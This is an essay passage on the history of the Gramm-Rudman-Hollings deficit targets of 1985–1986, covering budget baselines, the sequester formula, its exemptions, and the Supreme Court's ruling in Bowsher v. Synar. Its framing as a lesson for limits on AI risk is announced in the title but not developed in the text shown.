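# The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Deficit Targets, 1985–1990, and What They Suggest About Falling Limits on AI Risk

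## The federal budget and its deficits before 1985

The Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985 (the 1985 Act) set a limit on the United States federal deficit for each year from 1986, lowered the limit in steps to zero in 1991, and required automatic spending cuts if the deficit looked likely to exceed it. The law became known as Gramm-Rudman-Hollings after its Senate sponsors, Republicans Phil Gramm of Texas and Warren Rudman of New Hampshire and Democrat Ernest Hollings of South Carolina. Congress raised the limits in 1987 and abandoned them in 1990. A government could in principle limit the estimated risk of an AI-caused catastrophe and lower that limit on a schedule, so the 1985 Act's record is of some interest outside budgeting.

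### Terms and offices

The federal fiscal year runs from October 1 to September 30 and is named for the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 1986 began on October 1, 1985. Outlays are the payments the government makes. The Congressional Budget Office, in a plain-language guide, defines the deficit as the amount by which outlays exceed revenues in a fiscal year. The government borrows to cover the difference, so each deficit adds to the federal debt.

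Congress controls spending in two ways. It sets discretionary spending each year in appropriations acts, which pay for nearly all of defense and for the running of most agencies. Direct spending, also called mandatory spending, follows from standing law, without a vote on the yearly total. Social Security, for example, pays everyone who meets the conditions in the statute, by a formula also set there, until Congress changes the law. In fiscal 1985 entitlements and other direct spending accounted for about $436 billion of an expected $949 billion in outlays, and net interest on the debt for another $130 billion.

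Three offices supply or check the budget figures. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which answers to the President, assembles the President's annual budget request to Congress and oversees how agencies spend their money. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) answers to Congress, which created it in 1974 to get forecasts and cost estimates that did not come from the White House. The General Accounting Office (GAO), now the Government Accountability Office, audits the government. Congress established it in 1921, in the same law that created OMB's predecessor. Its head, the Comptroller General, is an official of the legislative branch.

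Claims about savings depend on a baseline, which is a projection of spending, revenue and the deficit if current policy continues. Rudolph Penner (1985), then CBO's director, explained the office's conventions to the Senate Budget Committee in February. For taxes and direct spending, current policy meant the laws in force. Appropriations last only a year, so for most discretionary programs CBO raised the 1985 amounts with inflation. For defense it followed Congress's previous budget plan, in which funding grew about 5.5 percent a year after inflation. A "cut" in budget debates is usually measured from a baseline like this. When Congress decided later that year to let defense grow only with inflation, CBO counted $86 billion in savings over three years, although defense spending in dollars would still rise.

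Baselines also depend on the forecaster. Penner's figures put the 1990 deficit at $296 billion under current policy, while OMB's put it at $224 billion. OMB expected faster growth and much lower interest rates, with three-month Treasury bills at 5.0 percent in 1990 rather than CBO's 8.2 percent. Penner presented his own number as uncertain. CBO calculated that the 1990 deficit would be $126 billion if the economy matched its record in the 1960s and $425 billion if a recession came in 1987, a gap about as large as the central estimate.

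### The deficits of 1982 to 1985

The deficit averaged about $61 billion, or 2.5 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), in the five years before fiscal 1982. It then reached $128 billion (4 percent of GDP) in 1982 and $208 billion (6 percent) in 1983, according to *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (Lynch 2011). It dipped in 1984, then rose to $212 billion (5.1 percent) in 1985. The table gives the annual figures from *Budget Policy* (Poterba, Stockman and Schultze 1994), which measures the deficit as a share of gross national product (GNP), a slightly different total that was standard at the time.

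| Fiscal year | Outlays ($ billion) | Receipts ($ billion) | Deficit ($ billion) | Deficit (% of GNP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 590.9 | 517.1 | 73.8 | 2.8 |
| 1981 | 678.2 | 599.3 | 78.9 | 2.6 |
| 1982 | 745.7 | 617.8 | 127.9 | 4.1 |
| 1983 | 808.3 | 600.6 | 207.8 | 6.3 |
| 1984 | 851.8 | 666.5 | 185.3 | 5.0 |
| 1985 | 946.3 | 734.1 | 212.3 | 5.4 |

The United States had run far larger deficits in wartime (31 percent of GNP in 1943), but never in peacetime. Ronald Reagan, who took office in January 1981, won a large tax cut that year and was building up the armed forces. In *Opportunities to Improve the Appropriations Process*, Leon Panetta (2018) attributes the jump in the deficit between 1982 and 1983 largely to the tax cut, which he puts at $749 billion over five years. Panetta was a Democratic congressman in those years and later chaired the House Budget Committee. In the figures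 of Poterba and colleagues, the share due to taxes depends on the starting year. Between 1980 and 1983, receipts fell by 1.3 percent of GNP and outlays rose by 2.2 percent, which would make lower taxes responsible for roughly a third of the change. Between 1981 and 1983, receipts fell by 2.0 percent of GNP and outlays rose by 1.6 percent, so taxes account for somewhat more than half. The growth in spending came from defense, benefit payments to individuals, and interest.

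Part of the 1983 deficit was also due to the recession that had ended late in 1982, since tax receipts shrink and benefit payments grow when the economy is weak. Poterba and colleagues report an adjusted series that removes this effect by estimating the deficit at a constant 6 percent unemployment rate. For calendar 1983, the adjustment lowers the deficit from 5.2 percent of GNP to 2.6 percent. For 1985, it lowers the deficit only from 4.9 percent to 4.2 percent, so most of the deficit that remained after the recession was not due to a weak economy.

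This worried Penner. The economy grew by 6.8 percent in 1984, the fastest since 1951, yet that fiscal year's deficit was the second highest relative to GNP since the Second World War. Congress had raised taxes in 1982, and the Deficit Reduction Act of 1984, which people in Washington called a "downpayment", stopped the projected deficit from growing faster than the economy. But CBO still expected deficits of a little over 5 percent of GNP every year to 1990. Under that projection, the debt held by the public would rise from $1.3 trillion at the end of fiscal 1984 to $2.8 trillion at the end of 1990, and annual interest costs would rise from $130 billion in 1985 to $230 billion.

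Penner said that economists could not state the economic harm from deficits precisely. He noted that since 1950 net private saving had averaged 7.2 percent of GNP, and federal deficits had absorbed 1.1 percent of GNP. On the same accounting basis, the deficits of 1985 to 1990 would absorb 4.6 percent, leaving less for investment at home unless Americans saved more or foreigners lent more. He thought the living standards of later generations would gradually fall short of what they could have been, but he expected no sudden crisis.

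### The budget resolution and its limits

Congress sets out its own overall plan in a budget resolution, which the Congressional Budget Act of 1974 created. The resolution sets totals for spending, revenue and the deficit, and divides the spending among committees. It binds only Congress. It is not a law, the President neither signs nor vetoes it, and it does not itself release any money (Saturno 2023, *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process*). Congress enforces it only when a member raises a point of order, which is an objection that a bill would break the agreed totals, and the chamber can waive the rule.

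A point of order can stop a new bill, but it can't stop the deficit from growing under laws already in force. If Medicare costs rise because hospitals charge more, or income tax receipts fall because people lose their jobs, the deficit grows without a bill for members to object to. Saturno calls enforcement by point of order "not an effective means" of controlling direct spending under existing laws. Lynch cites the same gap as one of the reasons for the 1985 Act, whose sponsors wanted a limit that covered the effects of old laws as well as new ones.

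Congress did have a procedure for changing existing laws, called reconciliation. The budget resolution can instruct committees to draft changes, worth a stated amount, to the tax and spending laws they oversee. Congress can then combine the changes in a single bill, which the Senate debates under a time limit. Congress first used the procedure in 1980. In 1981 Republicans and conservative Democrats used it to pass what was then the largest spending cut in history, over the objections of the committees concerned. Like any other bill, a reconciliation bill must pass both chambers, and the President can veto it.

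### The deadlock over fiscal 1986

In 1985 Republicans held the White House and the Senate, and Democrats held the House. Reagan's budget for fiscal 1986 proposed a deficit of $180 billion, with deep cuts to domestic programs and a 5.9 percent increase for defense after inflation. The administration forecast that the deficit would fall to $82 billion by 1990. But CBO's Penner told senators in late February that it would stay at about $186 billion through the decade even if Congress adopted every cut, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Deficits Likely to Remain Above $180 Million, Budget Unit Says* (the headline should read "billion"). The forecasts differed mostly because the administration made more optimistic economic assumptions. Charles Schumer, then a Democratic congressman from New York, told OMB's director, David Stockman, that the numbers looked "cooked", which Stockman denied.

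House Democrats disliked a plan that cut programs for the middle class while defense grew, and Senate Republicans thought the deficit was too high. On April 30 the Senate voted 50 to 49 for a budget agreement between its Republicans and the White House (Voteview, *Key Vote 99th Congress*). The budget the Senate later passed withheld Social Security recipients' inflation increase for one year. Reagan reluctantly supported this, although he had promised in the 1984 campaign not to touch Social Security. The House budget kept the increase and gave defense no growth, even for inflation.

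Talks between the House and Senate began in June. During the summer Reagan withdrew his support for the Social Security provision, so the Republican senators who had voted for this unpopular measure gained nothing from it. In late July they proposed charging a $5-a-barrel fee on imported oil, delaying the indexing of tax brackets to inflation, and delaying benefit increases for Social Security and other federal pensions. Reagan rejected all three on July 29. "The President has sold us down the river again," said Slade Gorton, a Republican senator from Washington, in the Los Angeles Times' *GOP Senators Irked by Reagan's Budget Stance*. With taxes and Social Security excluded, the negotiators could only return to domestic programs, on which they had made no progress in seven weeks of talks.

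The negotiators settled on August 1, hours before the summer recess. The House approved the budget resolution by 309 to 119 and the Senate by 67 to 32. It contained no general tax increase, left Social Security benefits alone, let defense spending grow with inflation, and cut most other domestic programs to 10 to 30 percent below the level needed to maintain them. On paper it reduced the fiscal 1986 deficit by $55 billion, to $171.9 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *Budget Clears Congress but Falls Short in Cuts* (1985) reported that CBO put the saving at only $39 billion, because the budget committees had again assumed a stronger economy than CBO did. Congress also had yet to pass the laws that would produce the savings. Hollings told his fellow negotiators that they had "missed a glorious opportunity". Pete Domenici, the Republican chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, said that Congress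 would sooner or later have to face taxes and the large benefit programs.

Reagan concluded that "the budget process has failed", but Gilmour (1990) argues in *Reconcilable Differences?* that the procedures worked. They let a majority carry out a comprehensive plan whenever it had one, as in 1981 and again in 1982, when Congress raised taxes substantially. In his view, the deficits persisted because the House, the Senate and the President could not agree on how to reduce them, and no procedure could make them agree. The events of 1985 mostly support him. Each of the three had a plan for a smaller deficit, and each plan contained something that one of the others refused to accept. Under the existing rules, tax and benefit laws stayed in force when the three disagreed, so the deficit continued. The sponsors of the 1985 Act wanted a failure to agree to lead to automatic cuts instead.

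### The debt limit

They needed a bill that the House could not ignore and the President would have to sign, and the debt limit provided one. Federal law caps the government's total debt, including what it owes its own trust funds, and Congress has to pass a new law whenever borrowing approaches the cap. The cap reached $985 billion in 1981. Congress had raised it to $1,823.8 billion by October 1984, and on September 17, 1985, the debt was $25 million below that limit.

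The Senate Finance Committee's *Increase of Permanent Public Debt Limit* (1985) reported that around October 1 the Treasury would have to credit about $16 billion to the civil service retirement fund and $10 billion to the military one, along with an advance to Social Security and a smaller sum for Medicare. These credits would total about $40 billion in four days, and the Treasury would have to invest the money in federal securities that counted against the debt limit. Once the debt reached the limit, the Treasury could replace maturing bonds but could not add to the total. It could pay benefits, salaries and contractors only until its cash ran out, and the committee knew of no legal authority for choosing which bills to pay first.

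H.J.Res. 372 would raise the debt limit to $2,078.7 billion for fiscal 1986. Under a House rule of the time, the House had passed it without a separate vote when it adopted the budget resolution in August. The Senate had no such rule, so its members had to vote openly to allow a debt of more than $2 trillion, two months after a budget that many of them had called inadequate and with 22 Republican seats at stake in the 1986 elections.

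Gramm and Rudman presented their plan on October 3 as an amendment to the debt-limit bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress Looks at Sweeping Budget Cuts* (1985) observed that the plan appealed to members partly because it let them respond to public concern about the deficit without cutting any particular program yet. The article added that Congress could later loosen the new limits, as it had so often raised the debt ceiling. Reagan endorsed the amendment the next day and urged the Senate to vote at once because the Treasury's authority to borrow would run out on Monday (Reagan Library, 1985). A stopgap borrowing measure eased the immediate shortage the following week. By then the Senate had rejected an alternative from the Democratic leadership and, with votes from both parties, attached the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings amendment to the bill.

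## The 1985 Act: falling deficit targets and automatic cuts

The House and Senate negotiated over the amendment for two months and agreed on a final text on December 11, 1985. Reagan signed it the next day. The law, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 99-177* (1985), begins by raising the debt limit, and its second title is the 1985 Act.

### The targets

The Act set a "maximum deficit amount", or deficit target, for each of six fiscal years.

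| Fiscal year | Deficit target ($ billion) | Change from the year before ($ billion) | Margin ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 171.9 | – | 0 |
| 1987 | 144 | −27.9 | 10 |
| 1988 | 108 | −36 | 10 |
| 1989 | 72 | −36 | 10 |
| 1990 | 36 | −36 | 10 |
| 1991 | 0 | −36 | 0 |

The first target matched the deficit in the August budget resolution. If the official deficit estimate exceeded the target by more than the margin, the President had to order a sequester, an automatic and largely uniform percentage cut to all programs that the law did not exempt. In 1986 and 1991, any excess triggered a sequester.

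A sequester took place only if the excess passed the $10 billion margin, but it then had to remove the entire excess. For fiscal 1988, a deficit estimate of $117 billion would have led to no cuts, while an estimate of $119 billion would have led to cuts of $11 billion.

Congress fixed the targets in dollars and provided no way to adjust them if growth, inflation or interest rates differed from the forecasts. It also set them far below projected deficits. The target for 1990 was $36 billion, while CBO projected a deficit of $296 billion.

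The Act also changed what counted as the deficit. It took Social Security out of the regular budget totals but still counted its taxes and benefits when comparing the deficit with the target, so a Social Security surplus would help the government comply. Federal agencies that had been "off budget" now counted too. When the Federal Financing Bank, a government lender, bought loans that another agency had made or guaranteed, the purchase counted as that agency's spending.

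The Act did not itself cut any program or raise any tax. As Lynch notes, it left Congress and the President to negotiate how to reach the targets. It also directed the tax committees to draft a minimum tax on corporations and apply the revenue to the deficit, but it did not enact that tax.

The Act required the President and Congress to plan for the target. The President could not submit a budget with a deficit above it, and neither chamber could consider a budget resolution that exceeded it, except during a declared war. Congress had to publish the economic assumptions behind its resolution but could choose them, so it could meet the target on paper by assuming a strong economy.

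### The trigger and its timetable

OMB and CBO together estimated the deficit that decided whether a sequester took place, and GAO had the last word. Schick (1985), in *Explanation of the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985*, set out the timetable for fiscal 1987 and later years:

1. By August 20, OMB and CBO had to send GAO a joint estimate of revenue, outlays and the deficit for the coming fiscal year, as they stood on August 15. Where the two offices disagreed, they had to average their figures. If the deficit exceeded the target by more than the margin, they also had to list the cut to each account.
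2. On August 25, the Comptroller General had to report to the President and Congress. He could depart from the joint figures if he explained why.
3. On September 1, the President had to issue an initial order that carried out the Comptroller General's report without changing any number in it.
4. During September, Congress could pass savings of its own to shrink or remove the excess.
5. On October 1, the fiscal year began and agencies had to hold back the money that the order covered.
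6. On October 5, OMB and CBO had to revise their report to include laws and regulations adopted since August. GAO's revision followed on October 10.
7. On October 15, the President had to issue a final order. It canceled the money permanently or, if Congress had removed the excess, released it.
8. By November 15, GAO had to report on whether the final order complied with the Act.

This sequence was never carried out as written, because the Supreme Court struck down GAO's role in July 1986. Congress had included a fallback in case a court invalidated the reporting procedure. The two budget committees would put the cuts calculated by OMB and CBO into a joint resolution, and the cuts would take effect only if Congress passed the resolution and the President signed it.

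The estimate used a baseline much like CBO's usual one, but it held appropriations Congress had not yet passed at the previous year's dollar amounts, without adjusting for inflation. The official estimate therefore tended to be somewhat lower than a normal CBO projection.

The October revision had to use the same economic and technical assumptions as the August report, so only new laws and regulations could change the August measurement. Lynch calls that measurement a single "snapshot" of the budget. If the economy weakened in September, or farm subsidies cost more than expected, OMB and CBO could not take that into account.

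The Act required no further cuts if the actual deficit exceeded the estimate. If the estimate for fiscal 1988 had been $115 billion, within the margin, and the actual deficit had been $150 billion, the Act would have required no further cuts that year and no repayment the next. The 1989 target would still have been $72 billion, so Congress would have had to reduce the deficit by more in one year, but it could have met that target with another favorable forecast. If the estimate had instead been too high, any money cut would not have been restored, because the final order canceled it permanently.

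Under this kind of test, Congress and the President could easily avoid a sequester through an optimistic forecast or one-time savings, which lower one year's recorded deficit without lowering later ones. Lynch's examples of such savings are selling government assets and delaying payments until after the period the estimate covers. Gramm (2011), in *Gramm-Rudman as a Deficit Control Device*, told the Senate Finance Committee that a law of this type should include a "look-back" sequester, which would correct for any overrun after the government calculated the year's actual deficit. He thought this would keep the government close to its schedule before the targets became unachievable.

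### How the law divided the cuts

Half of the savings had to come from defense and half from all other programs, whatever had caused the excess.

A sequester took its first savings from the automatic inflation increases in a number of federal retirement and disability programs, including those for soldiers and civil servants. It canceled these increases completely unless that would save more than half of the excess, in which case it only reduced them. The loss was permanent because later increases could not make up for the skipped year's inflation. Half of the savings counted toward the defense share and half toward the nondefense share, even though many of the pensioners were civilians.

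The rest of the defense share came from a uniform percentage cut. It applied separately to each "program, project, and activity", so officials could not spare a favored weapon by cutting another more deeply. Schick counted more than 4,000 of these in defense. A second uniform percentage applied to the other programs. The order could not abolish any program or make anyone ineligible for a benefit.

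The Act measured the required savings in outlays, the money the government pays out in a year, but the President could not cut outlays directly. Congress gives agencies budget authority, which is legal permission to commit money, and the payments can follow over several years, as they do when the Navy orders a ship. A sequester canceled budget authority, and OMB and CBO estimated how much this would reduce outlays that year. Canceling a dollar of authority saved most of a dollar within the year for salaries, which are paid quickly, but only a few cents at first for weapons, where most of the savings came later.

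### Exempt programs and special limits

Many programs were wholly exempt. The largest was Social Security, whose benefits and inflation increases no order could touch. The list also included:

- interest on the debt;
- veterans' compensation and pensions;
- regular state unemployment benefits;
- Medicaid, food stamps, child nutrition, and the supplementary food program for women, infants and children;
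- Aid to Families with Dependent Children, which was then the main cash welfare program, and Supplemental Security Income for poor people who were elderly or disabled;
- the refundable part of the earned income tax credit, the Postal Service fund, and existing legal obligations of about 50 insurance and loan guarantee funds.

The exemptions protected benefits more than administrative spending. A sequester could cut the federal government's administrative expenses even in an exempt program, unless the law specifically exempted those expenses.

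Other programs had special limits. A sequester could lower Medicare's payments for each service by at most 1 percent in fiscal 1986 and 2 percent in later years. Doctors who had agreed to accept Medicare's rate as full payment could not charge patients for the difference. The same percentages limited cuts to veterans' medical care, the Indian health programs, and community and migrant health centers. For guaranteed student loans, borrowers would pay a fee half a percentage point higher and lenders would receive a slightly smaller subsidy. A sequester also could not lower federal pay rates, but it could cut agencies' payroll budgets, and an agency short of money might have to send staff home without pay. The lawmakers who negotiated the final text urged agencies to do this only if other savings were not enough.

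Each exemption raised the percentage for the programs that remained. Let *R* be the savings required from one half of the budget, *T* its total outlays, and *X* the outlays of exempt programs. The uniform percentage *p* is then

*p* = *R* / (*T* − *X*)

If a quarter of the spending is exempt, everything else takes a cut one-third larger than it would have without exemptions. If half is exempt, the cut doubles. The special limits add two more terms. With *L* for the outlays of programs that have their own limits and *S* for what those programs save,

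*p* = (*R* − *S*) / (*T* − *X* − *L*)

Giving a program a special limit raises the percentage cut for other programs whenever the program's own cut, *S* / *L*, is smaller than the uniform percentage would otherwise have been. Medicare's limit of 1 or 2 percent had this effect in any large sequester.

The formula also did not adjust for cuts Congress had already made. Lynch points out that a program already cut through ordinary legislation could be cut again in a sequester if spending grew elsewhere. A committee that made savings early therefore did not protect its own programs unless enough other committees did the same.

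### War and recession

A declaration of war by Congress automatically suspended the targets and the sequester, but military action without one did not. Congress had last declared war in 1942, so the fighting in Korea and Vietnam would not have qualified.

Congress could suspend the Act in a recession, but the suspension was not automatic. CBO had to notify Congress if CBO or OMB forecast or estimated that the economy would shrink in two consecutive quarters during a period running from the previous quarter to four quarters ahead. CBO also had to notify Congress if the Commerce Department reported growth below 1 percent in each of the two latest quarters. The majority leader of each chamber then had to introduce a resolution suspending the Act for the rest of the fiscal year, the following year, or both. The budget committees had five days to report the resolution, a final vote had to follow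 within another five, and members could not amend it. The suspension took effect only if both chambers passed the resolution and it became law. It did not undo a final sequester order that the President had already issued.

Under the text of the Act, a declared war suspended the law automatically, but a recession did not. Schick also wrote in his guide that there was no automatic suspension in a recession. In 2011, however, Gramm recalled that either a war or a recession suspended the law automatically.

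The distinction mattered because a recession raises the deficit, so a target fixed in dollars requires the largest cuts when the economy is weakest. A milder slowdown also raises the deficit, but if growth stayed above the thresholds, Congress had no fast procedure for suspending the targets.

### The fiscal 1986 sequester

Reagan signed the Act more than two months into fiscal 1986, so Congress wrote a shorter timetable for that year. OMB and CBO's *Sequestration Report for Fiscal Year 1986* (1986) appeared on January 15. The average of the two agencies' deficit estimates was $220.5 billion, $48.6 billion above the target. Congress had taken that target from its own budget, passed five months before the report.

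The Act required the government to remove only part of this excess. Because the cuts would begin on March 1, with seven months of the fiscal year left, the law first reduced the excess to seven-twelfths, or about $28 billion. It then capped the cuts at $11.7 billion, however large the excess was. With this cap, Congress had in effect decided in advance not to enforce most of the first year's target. Even with the full sequester, the estimated deficit would be $208.8 billion, or $36.9 billion over the target.

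Schick's guide goes through the calculation line by line. The table gives the main steps in billions of dollars.

| Step | Defense | Other programs |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the $11.7 billion | 5.85 | 5.85 |
| Minus half of the canceled pension increases | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Minus savings under special rules | – | about 0.45 |
| Savings still required | 5.35 | 4.9 |
| Outlays open to the uniform cut | 110.3 | 115.2 |
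| Uniform percentage | 4.9% | 4.3% |

The pension increases totaled $993.5 million, mostly for retired soldiers and civil servants. The government had suspended them on January 1, and the sequester canceled them entirely because they amounted to much less than half of the required savings.

Defense outlays totaled $272.8 billion. Of this, $99.4 billion would pay for commitments the government had already made, which a sequester generally could not cut. For fiscal 1986 only, the President could also exempt military personnel, and Reagan used this power to protect $63.1 billion. That left the $110.3 billion in the table. If he had not exempted personnel, the base would have been $173.4 billion and the rate about 3.1 percent instead of 4.9. He also used a one-year power to cut some defense programs by up to twice the uniform percentage and spare others in the same account, although he could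 not use it to close bases.

The exemptions had a larger effect on the other programs. In Schick's figures, the exempt low-income programs would cost $61 billion in fiscal 1986, regular unemployment benefits $18.2 billion, and veterans' compensation and pensions $14.3 billion. Adding these three groups to the base would have lowered the rate from 4.3 percent to about 2.3 percent. Interest accounted for another $137.4 billion, which the government could not have cut without defaulting on its debt.

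GAO's *Budget Reductions for FY 1986* (1986) followed on January 21. GAO accepted the averaged deficit estimate, changed about 40 nondefense accounts, mostly by small amounts, and added $6.3 billion of uncommitted defense money to the base. According to GAO's *Implementation of the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985* (1986), a summary of testimony given on January 22, this raised the defense money subject to cancellation by $309 million but left both percentages unchanged.

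Reagan issued the order on February 1, and it took effect on March 1. To save $5.4 billion in defense outlays that year, the government canceled $14.1 billion of defense budget authority. Procurement lost $6.9 billion in authority but accounted for only $0.9 billion of the year's savings. Operations and maintenance, where payments follow sooner, lost $3.9 billion and saved $2.9 billion. Much of the effect therefore fell after fiscal 1986. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that when the White House counted these later savings, it lowered its estimate of what was needed to meet the 1987 target from a range of $50 billion to $60 billion down to $38 billion. The $11.7 billion also included $0.4 billion that farm programs would not save until fiscal 1987, because the Act let the government credit those savings a year early.

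After the Supreme Court invalidated the order, Congress passed a separate resolution reaffirming the cuts. Reagan (1986) announced the resolution on July 31 in *Statement on Signing the Bill Ratifying the Sequestration Order*.

### The sequester as a threat

The sponsors did not think across-the-board cuts were good policy. Rudman called the plan "a bad idea whose time has come", according to Jonathan Rauch's 2005 Reason column, *Revive Gramm-Rudmann*. In an interview for the column, Rudman said he had never expected the law to work exactly as written, but that it had "a tremendous intimidation factor on a lot of people". Gramm testified in 2011, "It was never the objective of Gramm-Rudman to trigger the sequester". He said the threat was meant to force compromise.

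The argument is that the Act made failing to agree worse for both sides. In the deadlock of 1985, each side's existing programs had continued as before. Under the Act, a failure to agree would cut both the defense budget that Reagan was building up and the domestic programs that House Democrats were defending. Each side would then have a reason to accept a deal it disliked if it disliked the sequester more. Gramm added that the threat gave members of Congress some protection from voters, because they could defend an unpopular saving as better than cutting everything. He compared a budget law at its best to "a good stone wall to your back in a gunfight", and did not think any procedure would be enough on its own.

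The exemptions weakened this argument. Lynch reports the objection that defenders of exempt programs had less reason to negotiate, since a sequester would not cut those programs. The 1985 talks had failed largely over Social Security and taxes, and a sequester would neither cut Social Security benefits nor raise taxes. Supporters of Social Security and opponents of higher taxes could therefore both wait for one. The threat could still work on someone who also cared about a program that could be cut. Reagan opposed higher taxes, but he also wanted a larger defense budget, and he might have had to give up one to protect the other.

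Gramm defended the absence of automatic tax increases, arguing that they would make taxpayers pay for elected officials' failures and would virtually guarantee that the government missed its targets. But automatic spending cuts could create a similar problem, since a member who wanted smaller domestic programs might prefer a sequester to a negotiated deal. Requiring half of the cuts to come from defense made a sequester less attractive to many conservatives but did not remove the problem.

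Robert Reischauer, a former CBO director, doubted that a threat could produce an agreement. *The Broken Budget Process* (2011), the record of a House Budget Committee hearing, includes his conclusion that budget procedures are "much better at enforcing deficit reduction agreements" than at forcing politicians to reach them. His view is close to Gilmour's explanation of the 1985 deadlock. Gramm would reply that the Act, unlike earlier procedures, changed the consequences of disagreement.

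Even if the threat fell on the right people, it could work only if they believed Congress would let the cuts happen. The first sequester was small enough for Congress to tolerate. Without the $11.7 billion limit and the seven-twelfths rule, removing the whole $48.6 billion excess under the same formula would have required cuts of about 22 percent in the defense programs subject to the uniform cut and about 20 percent in the nondefense ones. Cuts that large would give both parties a strong reason to bargain, but also a reason to change the law. Gramm acknowledged this danger in 2011, when he said that once the government falls behind its targets, "the magnitude of the deficit begins to threaten your process".

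## 1986: the Supreme Court ruling and the first full-year target

Gramm's threat depended on cuts that would happen without another vote. In July 1986, before OMB and CBO had made their first estimate for a full fiscal year, the Supreme Court struck down the procedure that made the cuts automatic.

### The lawsuits

Mike Synar, a Democratic congressman from Oklahoma who had voted against the 1985 Act, sued within hours of Reagan signing it, and eleven other members of Congress later joined him. The National Treasury Employees Union, which represents federal workers, filed a nearly identical suit because the Act had suspended inflation increases in benefits for some of its members. In his signing statement, Reagan himself wrote that the Act was constitutionally defective because it let the Comptroller General supervise the President, and his Justice Department later argued against the law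 in court.

On February 7, 1986, six days after Reagan ordered the first sequester, a special three-judge panel that included Antonin Scalia ruled that the Comptroller General could not control the trigger. The panel rejected the claim that Congress had given away too much of its lawmaking power, because the Act contained detailed instructions for calculating the cuts. On July 7, the Supreme Court upheld the panel's decision by 7 to 2 in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). Charles Bowsher was the Comptroller General. A union member who had lost a benefit increase could sue, so the Court did not have to decide whether members of Congress could.

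### The majority and the dissents

Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for five justices, reasoned that the Constitution lets Congress remove an officer who carries out the laws only through impeachment, which requires treason, bribery or another serious offense. He argued that an official has to please whoever can dismiss him, so if Congress kept an easier way to dismiss such an officer, it would in effect be carrying out the laws itself.

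The 1921 law that created the office of Comptroller General gave Congress an easier way to remove him than impeachment. It could pass a joint resolution citing "inefficiency", "neglect of duty" or "malfeasance", among other grounds. Burger thought these terms broad enough to cover many kinds of disagreement with Congress. Congress could override a presidential veto of the resolution with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

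Burger rejected the argument of the Act's defenders that the Comptroller General's task was mechanical and did not amount to carrying out a law. He reasoned that the Comptroller General had to interpret the Act, judge the facts behind the estimates and decide the cuts to each program, and that the President then had to order those cuts unchanged.

Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Thurgood Marshall, agreed with the result but not the majority's reasoning. Stevens doubted that the removal power made the Comptroller General subservient, since Congress had never used it or threatened to use it over policy. He objected instead that the Comptroller General worked for Congress and would be making policy for the whole country. Stevens wrote that Congress can make such policy only by passing a bill and sending it to the President, and cannot hand the job to one of its own agents.

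In dissent, Justice Byron White called the majority's view of the separation of powers "distressingly formalistic". None of the six Comptrollers General since 1921 had faced even a threat of removal. Removing one required a hearing, a cause listed in the law, and either the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. White considered this harder than impeachment and conviction. He thought it sensible to give the calculation to such an independent official, because Congress had tried to leave little room for political choice in it. Burger answered that the separation of powers could not depend on a judge's view of whether an officer was on good terms with Congress.

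Justice Harry Blackmun dissented over the remedy. If the 1921 removal power and the 1985 trigger could not coexist, he would have struck down the removal power, which Congress had never used. Both chambers had asked the Court to do this if it found a conflict. Burger declined, partly because the 1985 Act specified what should happen if a court invalidated the trigger. He also doubted that Congress would have wanted a Comptroller General who might then answer to the President.

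### Why Congress had chosen GAO

OMB could have controlled the trigger without this constitutional problem, but the House did not trust the President's budget office to be neutral. Neutrality mattered because whoever made the final estimate could decide whether a sequester took place and how large it was. The lower court, in a passage that Burger quoted, described GAO's role as "a carefully considered protection" against OMB's perceived bias and doubted that the automatic cuts would have passed without it.

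CBO was not a promising alternative because Congress appoints its director, and Blackmun noted that an official appointed by Congress cannot exercise significant authority under federal law. The Comptroller General seemed to avoid both problems. The President nominated him, the Senate confirmed him, and he served a single 15-year term. In 1985, Richard Gephardt, a Democratic congressman from Missouri, described the arrangement as "a wall" that took the decisions away from both the President and Congress.

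After the ruling, Congress could restore an automatic trigger only by giving it to someone outside its control. GAO's *The Supreme Court's Ruling in Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), published on July 24, noted that Congress was considering several replacements and urged care in changing GAO's relationship with either branch. The Act's Senate sponsors wanted a new automatic procedure by September, but House Democratic leaders resisted their version. Congress did not agree on a replacement until 1987, when it gave the trigger to OMB.

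### The fallback procedure

The ruling left the deficit targets, the exemptions and the formula for the cuts in force. OMB and CBO still had to estimate the deficit and calculate a sequester, and CBO told Congress the following year that the decision had "no bearing on the work the law assigns us". The ruling changed what happened after the two offices finished their report.

Under the fallback procedure, the two budget committees, sitting as a Temporary Joint Committee on Deficit Reduction, had five days to turn the report into a joint resolution. Both chambers then had to vote on the resolution without amending it.

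Under this procedure, the cuts would take effect only if the House, the Senate and the President all approved them, or if Congress overrode a veto, so a deadlock would again leave existing programs alone, as it had in 1985. Members of Congress still had reason to fear the procedure, because they would have to vote openly for or against across-the-board cuts.

Congress first used the fallback to save the fiscal 1986 sequester. The Supreme Court had delayed the effect of its judgment for up to 60 days to give Congress time to do this. The joint committee reported its resolutions on July 17, and both chambers passed a comparable measure the same day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sequestration Procedures Under the 1985 Balanced Budget Act*. Reagan signed it on July 31, which kept the full $11.7 billion of cuts in force. This was an easy test because the cuts had been in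 effect since March and only two months of the fiscal year remained. Approving new cuts for fiscal 1987, shortly before the November elections, would be harder.

### The August estimate for fiscal 1987

In February 1986, Penner projected a fiscal 1987 deficit of $181 billion, $37 billion above the $144 billion target. Congress later adopted a budget resolution that claimed to reduce the deficit to $142 billion, as the Los Angeles Times' *Minus Again in America* recalled that summer. But the economy grew at an annual rate of only 2.4 percent in the first half of the year, and deficit estimates rose.

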